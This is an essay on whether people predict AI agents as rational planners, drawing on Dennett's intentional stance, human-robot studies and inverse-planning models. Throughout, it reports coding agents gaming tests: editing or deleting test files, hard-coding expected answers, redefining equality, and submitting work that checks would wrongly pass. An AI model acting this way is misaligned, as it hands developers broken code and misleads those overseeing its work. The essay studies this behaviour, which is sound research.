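# Do people predict AI agents as if they were rational, goal-directed planners?

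## What it means to predict an AI agent as a rational planner

People often predict what something will do by considering what it wants and how it could get it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whatever is really inside it. This works well enough with other people, and most people also do it with pets, chess programs and sometimes printers. They may now also do it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Whether they do is a question for psychology, separate from whether they should, which depends on how the agents behave.

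Suppose a developer's program fails an automated test, which runs the program and compares the result with an expected value. The developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and change files and run commands, to fix the failing test. The agent can repair the program, or it can edit the test so that the wrong result counts as right. Either change makes the failure message disappear, and a supervisor deciding whether to watch the agent has to guess which one it will make.

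Agents do edit tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". They altered the tests in existing collections of coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could pass only by cheating. When a single expected value was changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from real software projects and 2.9% of short, self-contained ones. These rates are for a 2025 model on tasks it could not pass honestly, so cheating is probably less likely on an ordinary bug. But the gap between the two rates suggests that the supervisor's guess can be hard to get right.

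### Dennett's stances and his recipe

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing works as its makers intended. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that prediction is worthless and only physics will help. The intentional stance is for things that are too complicated to predict either way.

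Predicting an agent as a rational planner takes four steps. The predictor decides to treat it as rational, works out which beliefs an agent in its position should hold, does the same for its desires, and then predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett adds rules for the middle steps. The predictor assumes the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available, and needs a specific explanation for attributing a false belief. For people, the desires start with a familiar list (survival, food, comfort) and grow to include whatever the person sees as a means to these. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward.

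The supervisor can infer the coding agent's beliefs fairly easily. The agent has run the test and opened the source file, so it presumably knows that the test fails, roughly why, and that it has permission to change the test file. Its desires are harder to infer because it has no hunger or fear to start from, only an instruction, and "fix the failing test" fits a desire for a correct program and a desire for a clean test report equally well. A rational agent that wants a correct program will repair the program, but one that wants a clean report may well edit the test, so the recipe gives conflicting forecasts until the supervisor settles which goal the agent has.

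Even when an agent appears to break an explicit prohibition, it may be unclear whether it misread the developer or wanted something else. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues shortcuts taken by coding agents, describes one that changed the tests of the web framework Django after quoting an instruction that it "DON'T have to modify the testing logic". Read strictly, those words don't forbid changing the tests. In the terms of the recipe, misreading the developer is a fault in the agent's beliefs and wanting something else is a fact about its desires, but the edited file looks the same in both cases.

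Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, observes that when a prediction fails, the predictor first adjusts the beliefs ("he must not have heard") or the weights of the goals they attributed to the agent, and doubts its rationality only later. A supervisor who finds that an AI agent has edited a test will say that the agent must have wanted the test to pass. That may be true, but almost any single action can be made to look rational if one chooses the beliefs and desires afterwards. A satisfying explanation after the event is therefore weak evidence that the same person could have predicted the action.

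### When the recipe adds predictive power

Dennett raises the worry himself, using a lectern as his example. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, we can predict that it will rationally stay put, and it does. The prediction is correct but useless, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up its belief and desire to match.

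A thermostat is a slightly better case. A householder who doesn't know how it works can predict it correctly by saying that it turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. An engineer can make the same prediction from the mechanism alone, which is why Dennett calls the intentional reading a "handy and largely innocuous crutch". Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasts the thermostat with an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist who listed the mechanisms behind these behaviours would find nothing that they share and others lack. But the behaviours all get food, so describing the animal's goal captures a pattern, absent in the thermostat, that the mechanical description misses.

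The recipe is useful for predicting a chess computer. Someone with the program could in principle work out its reply to any move, and a physicist could do so by following the current through every switch, but Dennett held that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. An opponent does better to ask what the computer's best move would be. This seldom identifies the exact move, but in a typical position it narrows very many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

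By this standard the coding agent is much closer to the chess computer than to the thermostat, because nobody can predict its next command by working through the billions of numbers in a language model. It may meet Bennett's condition too. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating they saw into four methods: editing the tests, writing special code for the exact inputs tested, redefining "equals" so that every comparison comes out true, and counting calls to a function so that it can answer differently the next time. The code for these methods has little in common except that it makes the tests pass. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheating runs on the tasks with contradictory tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests (over 79% of the time), so a habit of editing tests would explain their cheating nearly as well as a goal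 would.

The chess example also shows a difficulty for supervisors. Dennett points out that the intentional stance is poor at predicting fine detail but good at slightly coarser forecasts. Someone using it can't predict a stock trader's exact orders, but may be able to predict that the trader will not buy utilities today. Dennett counts this neutrality about detail as a strength. For the failing test, the coarse forecast is that the agent will end with a passing test, which the supervisor could have guessed anyway. The supervisor cares only about which route the agent will take, and that is the kind of detail the stance predicts poorly.

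### A definition of the rational planner

Dennett gives no exact definition of rationality. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, complains that without one the stance cannot yield precise predictions, since two observers may both assume a rational robot and disagree about what the rational thing to do is. *Intentional Systems* does list what a judgment of rationality depends on: the system's goals and their weights, the constraints it works under, and the information it has, including misinformation. Adding the costs of acting gives a usable definition. A rational planner has goals, beliefs, a set of available actions and a cost for each, and it picks the action *a* that maximizes

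E[*V* | *a*, *B*] − *C*(*a*).

Here *V* is how good the outcome is by the agent's own goals, *B* is its beliefs, and *C*(*a*) is the action's cost in steps, time, effort or money. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. When several routes lead to the same outcome with the same certainty, only their costs differ, so the planner takes the one with the lowest cost. This special case is cost-minimizing behaviour. Psychologists have often tested for an even narrower version, in which being rational means taking the shortest path around any obstacles.

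An invented example shows how an agent's choice depends on both its goals and its beliefs. Suppose an agent values a passing test at 10 points and a correct program at another 10. Trying to repair the program takes away 4 points, and editing the test, which always works, takes away 1. The agent gets one attempt, and a failed repair earns nothing. If it thinks a repair has a 90% chance of success, repairing scores 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 and editing scores 10 − 1 = 9, so it repairs the program. If it thinks the chance is 60%, repairing scores 8, so it edits the test, even though its goals are the same. An agent that puts no value on a correct program edits the test in both cases. Someone who sees only the edited test therefore can't tell whether the agent is indifferent to the program or cares about it but doubts its own skill. Inverse planning is reasoning backwards from an action to the goals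 and beliefs that would make it sensible, and it has its own mathematical theory.

Predicting something as a rational planner assumes that it plans well. For animals, Dennett justifies this assumption by appealing to natural selection, which weeds out designs that respond badly to their surroundings. Training and repeated work against tests play a comparable role for coding agents, but they select for a score. In *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks ranging from small parsers to operating system kernels, some agents built features that worked individually but failed to share information with each other. Others stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of building a real program. Such an agent may be planning well, but toward a goal that isn't in the specification.

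### How a language-model agent produces its actions

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads a task, calls tools, receives the results and chooses its next action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program assembles a text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are numbers that stand for fragments of text. It then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software samples one, repeating this step to build up the output. The output is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The program carries out any tool request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop can repeat hundreds of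 times, and it ends when the model produces a message with no tool request.

No step in that loop lists the possible routes, estimates the effort each would take and selects the one that takes the least. A classical chess program does have such a step, since it generates candidate moves and tests their consequences. A language model may write out a comparison of options, and Codex gives it a tool for recording a plan. Training may also make short routes common. But the loop doesn't enforce any of these tendencies, so someone has to measure them. The loop also doesn't check that the goal has been reached, because a run ends when the model stops calling tools. Even the rule about beliefs weakens over a long task, because Codex replaces a prompt that grows too long with a shorter one, which may omit details that the agent read early on.

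An agent's written reasoning in one run can look very much like planning and still be a poor guide to what it will do in the next. *Why do models task game*, a study of agents that make unfinished work look finished, describes a run by DeepSeek v4 Pro, a 2026 model. The task was to get a chart to draw in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture, or else to undo the work and leave it as a draft. In its written reasoning, the model compared a safe version that took 224 milliseconds with one that took 143 but spoiled the picture. It noted that the automatic checks would miss the damage, and it submitted the faster version. Yet earlier in the same run it had twice rejected this shortcut and had once thrown away all its work. Only 2 of 77 runs ended with this cheat, so a supervisor who read that one transcript and expected the same cheat next time would nearly always have been wrong.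 The study does argue that the gaming is more than a crude habit, because the model's beliefs about oversight affect it.

Instructions are part of the input from which a model's text is sampled, and small changes in them can have large effects. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of runs when instructed to follow the specification and pass all tests. Removing the words about passing all tests left the rate above 85%. A longer prompt, with instructions to stop and report any flawed test, lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 33% for o3. A rational planner would also respond to being told what the developer wants, so the direction of the change is unsurprising. I doubt that many supervisors would have predicted its size or which of the added words caused it.

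### Talk, prediction and success

Three claims are easily confused: that people talk about an agent as if it had goals, that they predict its behavior as if it were rational, and that those predictions are correct. Evidence for one may not support the others.

Datteri uses a robot vacuum cleaner to show that describing a robot in mental terms differs from predicting that it will act rationally. Two observers agree that the robot believes its battery is low, believes the charger is in the kitchen and wants to recharge. One expects it to do whatever is most rational given those beliefs and that desire. The other has only learned a rule, that the robot heads for the room where it believes the charger is, and may have learned others, such as that it sometimes turns a full circle and stops. The two will often make the same forecast, until the robot meets a situation where the rational choice differs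 from what the rule predicts. Mental-state attribution, which means describing behaviour by beliefs, desires or intentions, therefore doesn't establish whether the speaker expects rational action, and questionnaires that ask people to choose between descriptions of a robot measure only the attribution. Conversely, an engineer can predict what a device will do by assuming it is well fitted to its job, without attributing any beliefs to it.

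To find out whether a supervisor predicts the coding agent as a rational planner, a researcher can say that the bug is a one-letter typo, then that it would take a week to find, and ask each time whether the agent will edit the tests. A supervisor who treats the agent as a rational planner should expect more test-editing when the bug is harder to find, while one who thinks "these things always edit the tests" should give the same answer both times, even if they talk freely about what the agent wants.

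According to Dennett, anyone can adopt the intentional stance toward anything, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. Even if that is right, the stance may not make a supervisor better at forecasting. To be useful for prediction, it has to beat simpler methods, and the simplest is to count past behaviour. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software-project tasks with contradictory tests, and a forecaster can use that number without any theory of what GPT-5 wants. The design stance sometimes works better still. If the test files are read-only, the supervisor knows that the agent won't change them, though Zhong and colleagues found that it could still write special code for the tests.

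## Whether people explain artificial agents by beliefs and goals

Most research on whether people attribute mental states to machines concerns robots, and most of it relies on questionnaires. When researchers supply the explanations, people are quite willing to choose ones that refer to what a robot wants or believes, though how willing depends a good deal on the alternatives offered.

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) compared how people interpret the same behavior in a person and in a robot. Ninety Swedish-speaking university students saw pictures of a character named Ellis doing eight things in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional each behavior was on a seven-point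 scale. They also rated the plausibility of seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and a personality trait. Intentionality averaged 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. The plausibility ratings differed significantly in only 12 of 56 comparisons (seven causes for each of eight behaviors).

Most of those 12 differences involved goals or personality. Students rated a goal as a somewhat better explanation for the robot's mishaps than for the person's (2.3 against 1.4 for the burnt cake, 2.5 against 1.6 for a broken glass), although all four ratings are low. The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about whether the robot's bad behavior also seemed more intentional.

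The nearly equal averages are weaker evidence than they look, partly because some captions already implied an intention. Anyone who accepts that "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" has to attribute an intention to Ellis. The averages also hide disagreement between raters. Thellman and colleagues report agreement on intentionality of 0.99 for the person and 0.97 for the robot, where 1 is perfect, but these figures describe the reliability of an average over more than forty raters, which is nearly always high. The standard formula for converting them to single raters gives roughly 0.7 for the person and 0.4 for the robot, so individual students differed quite a lot about what the robot meant to do.

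### Choosing between a mind and a mechanism

People tend to prefer a mechanical explanation when they are offered one. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. In one story, iCub leans toward an opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. For this story, participants moved a slider between two descriptions, that iCub "was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and that it "was unbalanced for a moment". Scores ran from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mentalistic).

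The average score was 40.73, slightly toward the mechanical end of the slider, but the averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. People tended to push the slider well to one side, so they could explain the same robot's behavior by a desire in one story and by a malfunction in the next. Among the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 had an average score on the mechanical side and 27 on the mentalistic side.

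Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance toward this robot. Their statistical test supports only a weak form of that claim, because it compares the average with 0, a score people would get only by choosing the mechanical extreme in every story. They also have no human score to compare with the average of 40.73. They tried the questionnaire with a human actor, but participants found it very strange and saw the actor as robotic.

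The mechanical descriptions are also less mechanical than they seem. Before the study, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without knowing that the sentences described a robot. The mechanical sentences averaged 4.3, and Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 of the pairs. Datteri thinks the final version still has this problem. One mechanical option is that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements". A robot that tracks a hand presumably has some internal representation of where the hand is, so someone who picks that option may still be attributing a kind of mental state to the robot.

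*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Socially interactive behavior seems to alter this pattern, and attribution also depends on the observer's age and motivation and on the robot's appearance and behavior. The review also found that questionnaire answers sometimes conflict with brain activity and non-verbal behavior. In a brain-scanning study by Chaminade and colleagues, people played rock-paper-scissors against a human, a humanoid robot and a random number generator. They had heard that the robot had a strategy for winning, yet two brain regions associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human. Conversely, *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that people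 often describe robots as programmed machines when asked for an opinion, but may intuitively treat the same robots as having minds.

Language models are hard to place in the order from computers to humans, because they have no body but converse better than any robot in these studies. In a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), summarized in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience and other mental states to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants rated language models on 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Some had first watched a video that explained how the models generate text, and others one that presented them as possible companions.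 As the title reports, the companion video affected the ratings. Both studies concern chatbots or language models in general, and people who believe that ChatGPT has intentions may still be unable to predict which command a coding agent will run next.

### Four questions about a robot's mind

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers have been running four questions together:

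- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing mental states to robots help people predict them?

Answering one of these questions tells us very little about the others. Someone watching a cartoon can know that Donald Duck is angry because the chipmunks are stealing his popcorn without believing that he has a mind. People do the same with robots. Thellman and Ziemke cite work by Fussell and colleagues suggesting that a person may deny that a robot has a mind shortly after describing its behavior in mental terms.

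Recent answers to the second question are mostly negative. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish speakers about today's robots. Forty-seven chose the statement that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 16 said they didn't know, and 3 said that robots have them. Asked whether robots could ever have them, 34 said no, 20 didn't know, and 12 said yes. This was a small pilot with a convenience sample, but 60 of the 66 kept their answer about whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions after working through questions on the nature of thinking, so they don't seem to have answered at random.

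These denials may not affect prediction. On Dennett's view, as Datteri (2025) explains it, two people who ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a robot should predict the same behavior, even if only one of them thinks those states are real. Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence to the contrary. A supervisor who insists that a coding agent is "just a program" could still be predicting its next step from the goals they ascribe to it, and asking them whether it has a mind would not reveal this.

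Thellman and Ziemke's main criticism is that researchers had barely studied the fourth question. They consider it beyond dispute that people interpret robots in mental terms, but call the predictive value of doing so "largely unassessed". Earlier studies had measured brain activity, trust, judgments of intention and choices between descriptions, but very few had tested what people expected a robot to do next. One exception, by Sciutti and colleagues, recorded people's eyes moving to the goal of a robot's action before the robot got there. Thellman and Ziemke argue that future studies must measure people's predictions and show that those predictions come from a particular mental state the person has attributed to the robot.

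They propose the false-belief task because it meets both requirements. In the best-known version, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the participant predicts where Sally will look. If nobody had moved the object, the participant could predict correctly without considering Sally's beliefs. Once it has moved, only a participant who attributes a false belief to Sally has a reason to point to the old place. A researcher could easily build a version for coding agents by letting the agent read a file, changing the file without telling it, and asking a developer which version the agent will work from.

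### Predicting a robot from what it can perceive

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, ran such a task with 155 people, using videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the videos, a ball lies in one of two baskets in front of the robot. Someone draws a curtain across the robot's view and moves the ball to the other basket, and then the robot has to point to where the ball is. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before either arm moved, and Thellman and Ziemke counted that look as a prediction.

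With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 looks went to the arm on the side of the old basket, so people assumed that the robot couldn't see through the cloth. With a clear shower curtain, 4 of 10 looks went to the old side and 6 to the new, which is no better than guessing. People apparently weren't sure whether a robot can see through transparent plastic. A further experiment used baskets that made distinctive noises, so that a human behind the blackout curtain could have heard the ball move. All eight looks went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people credited the robot with human-like hearing, but under their own scheme, looks to the arm they report mean that people assumed the robot had not heard the ball. It is best not to rely on this result until the discrepancy is resolved.

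Participants in the two curtain conditions then watched the robot find the ball despite the blackout curtain or fail to find it behind the clear one, contrary to ordinary expectations. The share of correct predictions was 26% in the first of five trials, then 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%, so most of the improvement followed a single observation. Telling people about the robot's eyesight in advance helped less. Participants who had read a notice such as "CANNOT see through structures that are transparent to humans" predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the notice clearly helped in the blackout trial.

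All these percentages rest on few data, because on average only 38% of participants made a usable look in any one test trial. With only ten looks in the clear-curtain condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate preference. Participants may also have improved with practice without getting better at tracking the robot's beliefs. The robot always pointed to the ball when it was behind the blackout curtain and to the other basket when it was behind the clear one, so participants could have learned either pattern without thinking about what the robot saw. Swapping the curtains in a later trial would have helped to separate the two explanations.

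A later study, *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people's predictions about a robot can be unrelated to their stated opinions of it. In the study, 155 online participants watched a humanoid robot follow a ball hidden under one of two cups while a person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Only 19% predicted that the robot would find the ball. Those predictions were related to how participants later played a game with a virtual version of the robot, but not to how they rated its ability to reason about other people's intentions. Seeing the robot succeed changed the ratings but not how participants played. This is a reason for researchers who study supervisors to record what supervisors do with an agent as well as what they say about it.

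### Attributing a mind without expecting rationality

Even if everyone in the curtain experiment had predicted the robot perfectly, they might not have been treating it as rational. They could have been applying a rule, "it points to wherever it believes the ball is", without asking whether pointing there is sensible. Datteri makes this objection to research on robots and the intentional stance as a whole, and he thinks this research captures only half of the stance.

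An observer can also attribute beliefs to a robot and expect it to act irrationally. Someone watching Datteri's vacuum cleaner, whose charger is in the kitchen, might expect it to do the least rational thing. An observer could even predict a robot's behavior by assuming that it reasons badly. For example, if the robot believes that if today is Friday then it is laundry day, and it learns that it is laundry day, the observer would expect it to conclude that today is Friday.

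The difference matters when people have to act on their expectations. Datteri imagines a pedestrian who sees an autonomous car approaching a crossing. The pedestrian may be convinced that the car wants to avoid hurting anyone, which would make stopping the rational action. But if they also think that cars sometimes fail to act on what they want, they will step back. This pedestrian would answer a questionnaire about the car's desires in the same way as one who walks straight out.

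The argument succeeds against the questionnaires because participants who read the stories about iCub never have to choose between a sensible and a senseless way of pursuing the same goal. A participant who says that iCub was trying to cheat may think that it cheats cleverly, or that it leans toward every card it sees.

Attributing a goal is probably closer to assuming rationality than Datteri suggests, though. We can read iCub's lean as an attempt to cheat only because leaning would help it see the cards. If it had turned its back on the table, nobody would offer that explanation. So people who describe an action in mental terms usually assume at least that the action suits the goal, which is a much weaker assumption than that the agent is a rational planner. The participants also didn't have to work out the goal themselves, since Marchesi and colleagues had written it into the sentence.

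Rules also become clumsy when circumstances change. An observer who relies on them needs one rule for an open kitchen door, another for a closed door and a third for a bin left in front of the charger. Assuming that the robot is rational covers all three. If people make similar, sensible predictions for situations in which they have never seen the robot, the simplest explanation is that they expect it to act rationally. Datteri's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the existing studies can't establish whether people have that expectation.

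To meet the objection, a study would need to fix the robot's goal and beliefs, then change something that should matter only to a rational agent. Otherwise, a vacuum cleaner that seems irrational for heading away from the kitchen could seem rational to someone who supposes it believes there is a better charger in the dining room. Datteri suggests adapting an infant experiment by Gergely and colleagues, in which a ball takes a curved path around an obstacle. When the obstacle is removed, an observer who expects rational movement should expect a straight path, while one who has only learned what the ball usually does should expect the curve again.

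A good test for the vacuum cleaner would put a wall between the robot and the kitchen, so that the only way to the charger starts in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks the robot always turns toward the charger's room will predict that it gets stuck at the wall, while someone who expects a rational planner will predict the detour. Adding a second, longer detour would show whether people also expect the robot to choose the shorter one. The researcher should ask for probabilities, since a person may expect the robot to take the sensible route usually but not always.

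### What observers read into a learning agent

Some people bring up efficiency without being prompted about rationality. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied observers of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the first study, nine people watched a game character learn to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and made 264 separate statements about what they saw. Fifty were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned.

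The program controlling the character was very simple. It kept a table estimating how much reward would follow each possible move from each square. After every move, it updated the estimate for that move using the reward it had received and the highest estimate for any move from the next square. Yet one observer said that the character had ruled out two rows and "thinks whether he can take the third". Others thought it was looking for the quickest route or trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although safety was not part of the reward. Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may project their own understanding of a task onto the agent and so attribute to it a kind of deliberation that the program doesn't perform.

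This first study made such readings likely because the character looked like an elf and one of the two questions was "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" For the second study, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with a plain cleaning robot and added a simulated robot arm that pushes a box of medicine across a table. Thirty-four people watched three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and answered open questions about its goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. In their 816 answers, they still mentioned many goals beyond finishing the task. For example, they wrote that the cleaner wanted "to clean the room efficiently" and that the arm wanted to be quick, accurate or safe.

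Wanting to clean efficiently is close to the cost-minimizing part of the definition of a rational planner, so these answers come closer to attributing rationality than anything in the iCub questionnaire. But they describe videos people had just watched. Someone who says the robot wants to be efficient might not predict that it will take a shorter route when a vase disappears, and Hilpert and colleagues didn't ask for that prediction. The question also still invited answers about goals ("What goals/knowledge do you think the robot has in this video?"), and participants had read about each robot's objectives and rewards beforehand.

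Even so, one observer wrote "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind", and others described the robot's moves as random or said that it wasn't making decisions at all. By the final videos, when the robot could do the task, observers had almost stopped saying that it lacked knowledge. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned also followed its actual progress, including the point at which one robot overtook the other. The observers therefore based their judgments on what the robots did, and didn't assume from the start that every robot had a plan.

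## How observers infer goals from actions

An observer needs to know an agent's goals to predict its actions from them, and often the only evidence is what the agent has done so far. The psychological theory of inverse planning holds that people infer an agent's goals from its actions, then use the most likely goals to predict its next action. Psychologists have tested the theory by comparing its numerical predictions with people's judgments, mostly about animated figures that move around a simple map.

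### The calculation

The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each goal the agent might have, before it has done anything. The observer also needs to know how likely each available action would be under each goal. Researchers usually calculate this from a Boltzmann-rational planner, which chooses better actions more often but not always:

P(*action* | *goal*) ∝ exp(−β × *cost*)

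Here *cost* is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that begins with the action and reaches the goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each action is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values for all available actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this form, and other papers replace cost with expected utility.

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely under every goal, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from watching. At a very high β, the agent nearly always follows the most efficient plan, so a single wasteful step almost rules a goal out. At moderate values, a wasteful step makes a goal less likely but doesn't rule it out. When researchers fit β to people's answers, the result describes how reliable people expect the agent to be,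 which may differ from how reliable it is.

Once the agent has acted, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

P(*goal* | *actions*) ∝ P(*actions* | *goal*) × P(*goal*)

A goal becomes more probable if the observed actions were more likely under that goal than under the others. To predict the next action, the observer averages its probability under each goal, weighting each goal by how probable it now seems. In Dennett's recipe, the predictor uses general knowledge to work out what the agent wants. Inverse planning adds a way to learn this from the agent's behavior.

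The failing test can serve as an example, with invented numbers. A supervisor thinks the coding agent is equally likely to want to repair the program or only to get the test to pass. For an agent that wants to repair the program, the easiest plan takes 4 units of effort if it opens the source file first and 6 if it opens the test file first. For an agent that only wants the test to pass, these numbers are reversed. The supervisor sets β at 0.5.

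If the agent only wants a passing test, opening the test file scores exp(−0.5 × 4) = 0.135 and opening the source file scores exp(−0.5 × 6) = 0.050. Dividing the first score by the sum of both gives a 73% chance that it opens the test file. If the agent wants to repair the program, the same calculation gives 27%. The two goals started out equally likely, so when the agent opens the test file, the observer's probability that it only wants a passing test rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

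Suppose the agent then meets a second failing test with the same costs and again opens the test file first. The probability becomes 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88. For a third such test, the supervisor should predict that the agent will open the test file first with probability 0.881 × 0.731 + 0.119 × 0.269 = 0.68. This forecast is less certain than the supervisor's belief about the goal because, with a β of 0.5, the agent often does something else. Even a supervisor who was sure of the goal would give the action only a 73% chance.

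The result depends on what the supervisor assumes. The first action alone would raise the probability to 0.98 with β at 2, but only to 0.55 with β at 0.1. A supervisor who started 90% confident that the agent wanted to repair the program would still slightly favor that goal after both actions. The assumed costs matter just as much. A careful programmer may well read a test before touching the program, and if the repairing agent's cost is the same whichever file it opens first, the first action raises the probability only to 0.59. The supervisor also can't use the calculation to infer a goal they never listed.

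### Watching a dot in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed an early version of the model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) to account for findings with infants and for adults' predictions. In their main test of it, reported in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they showed 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool animations of a dot moving across a grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The model assigned a penalty of 1 to a straight step or to standing still and √2 to a diagonal step, so the plan with the lowest total penalty was the shortest path. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

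The most revealing comparison was between a solid wall and a wall with a gap. When the wall was solid, a dot going around it could equally well have been heading for A or B, and people rated the two about the same. When a gap offered a shortcut to B, the same movement made people think B much less likely. They were judging the dot's path against a better route it could have taken, as the theory predicts.

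Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved toward. One version gave the dot a single fixed goal, a second let the goal change, and the third allowed a stop on the way to the final goal. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched a dot reach its goal and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

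| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in retrospect | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 in the first column is only slightly higher than the simple rule's 0.96, because on most trials the dot was plainly heading for one goal and any sensible method gives the same answer. The methods differ when the latest step is equally good for A and B. On those trials, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap. The simple rule gave the two nearly equal ratings, so people were evidently using the whole path.

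The route experiment matters most for prediction. Participants predicted whether the dot would take a direct route or one that passed through a spot it had visited before. The fixed-goal model always rated the direct route as more likely, and its forecasts were unrelated to people's. People who had seen the dot make a detour through that spot predicted that it would go there again, especially if the detour was long or the dot had made it from several starting places. They seem to have inferred that the dot had a goal at that spot, which would make the detour efficient, rather than concluding that the dot was careless.

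This tendency could mislead an observer, since any path can look efficient if the observer assumes enough errands along the way. The model reduces this risk by assigning complicated goals a lower prior, so it treats a small wobble as noise but a repeated detour as part of a plan. People's ratings followed the same pattern. A supervisor who sees a coding agent open an unrelated log file before every repair would probably also look for a reason, even if the agent did it only out of habit.

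How rational people expect an agent to be apparently depends on what they read about it and what they see it do. The best-fitting β was 2.0 for the first experiment, 0.5 for the second and 5.0 for the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people expected a noisier agent in the second experiment partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the creatures decided where to go, and partly because the task was harder. β was highest in the third experiment, where the paths were cleaner.

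The instructions also described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species and, in the first experiment, said they were heading for goals. The results therefore show how people reason about something they already accept as an agent with a goal. They don't show whether people would see an unexplained dot, or a computer program, as such an agent. The ratings were also averaged across participants, and an average can match a model closely even if few individuals do.

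### Inferring what an agent believes

In the maze experiments, the dot could see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied agents who could see only part of their surroundings. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck parked there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought a Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

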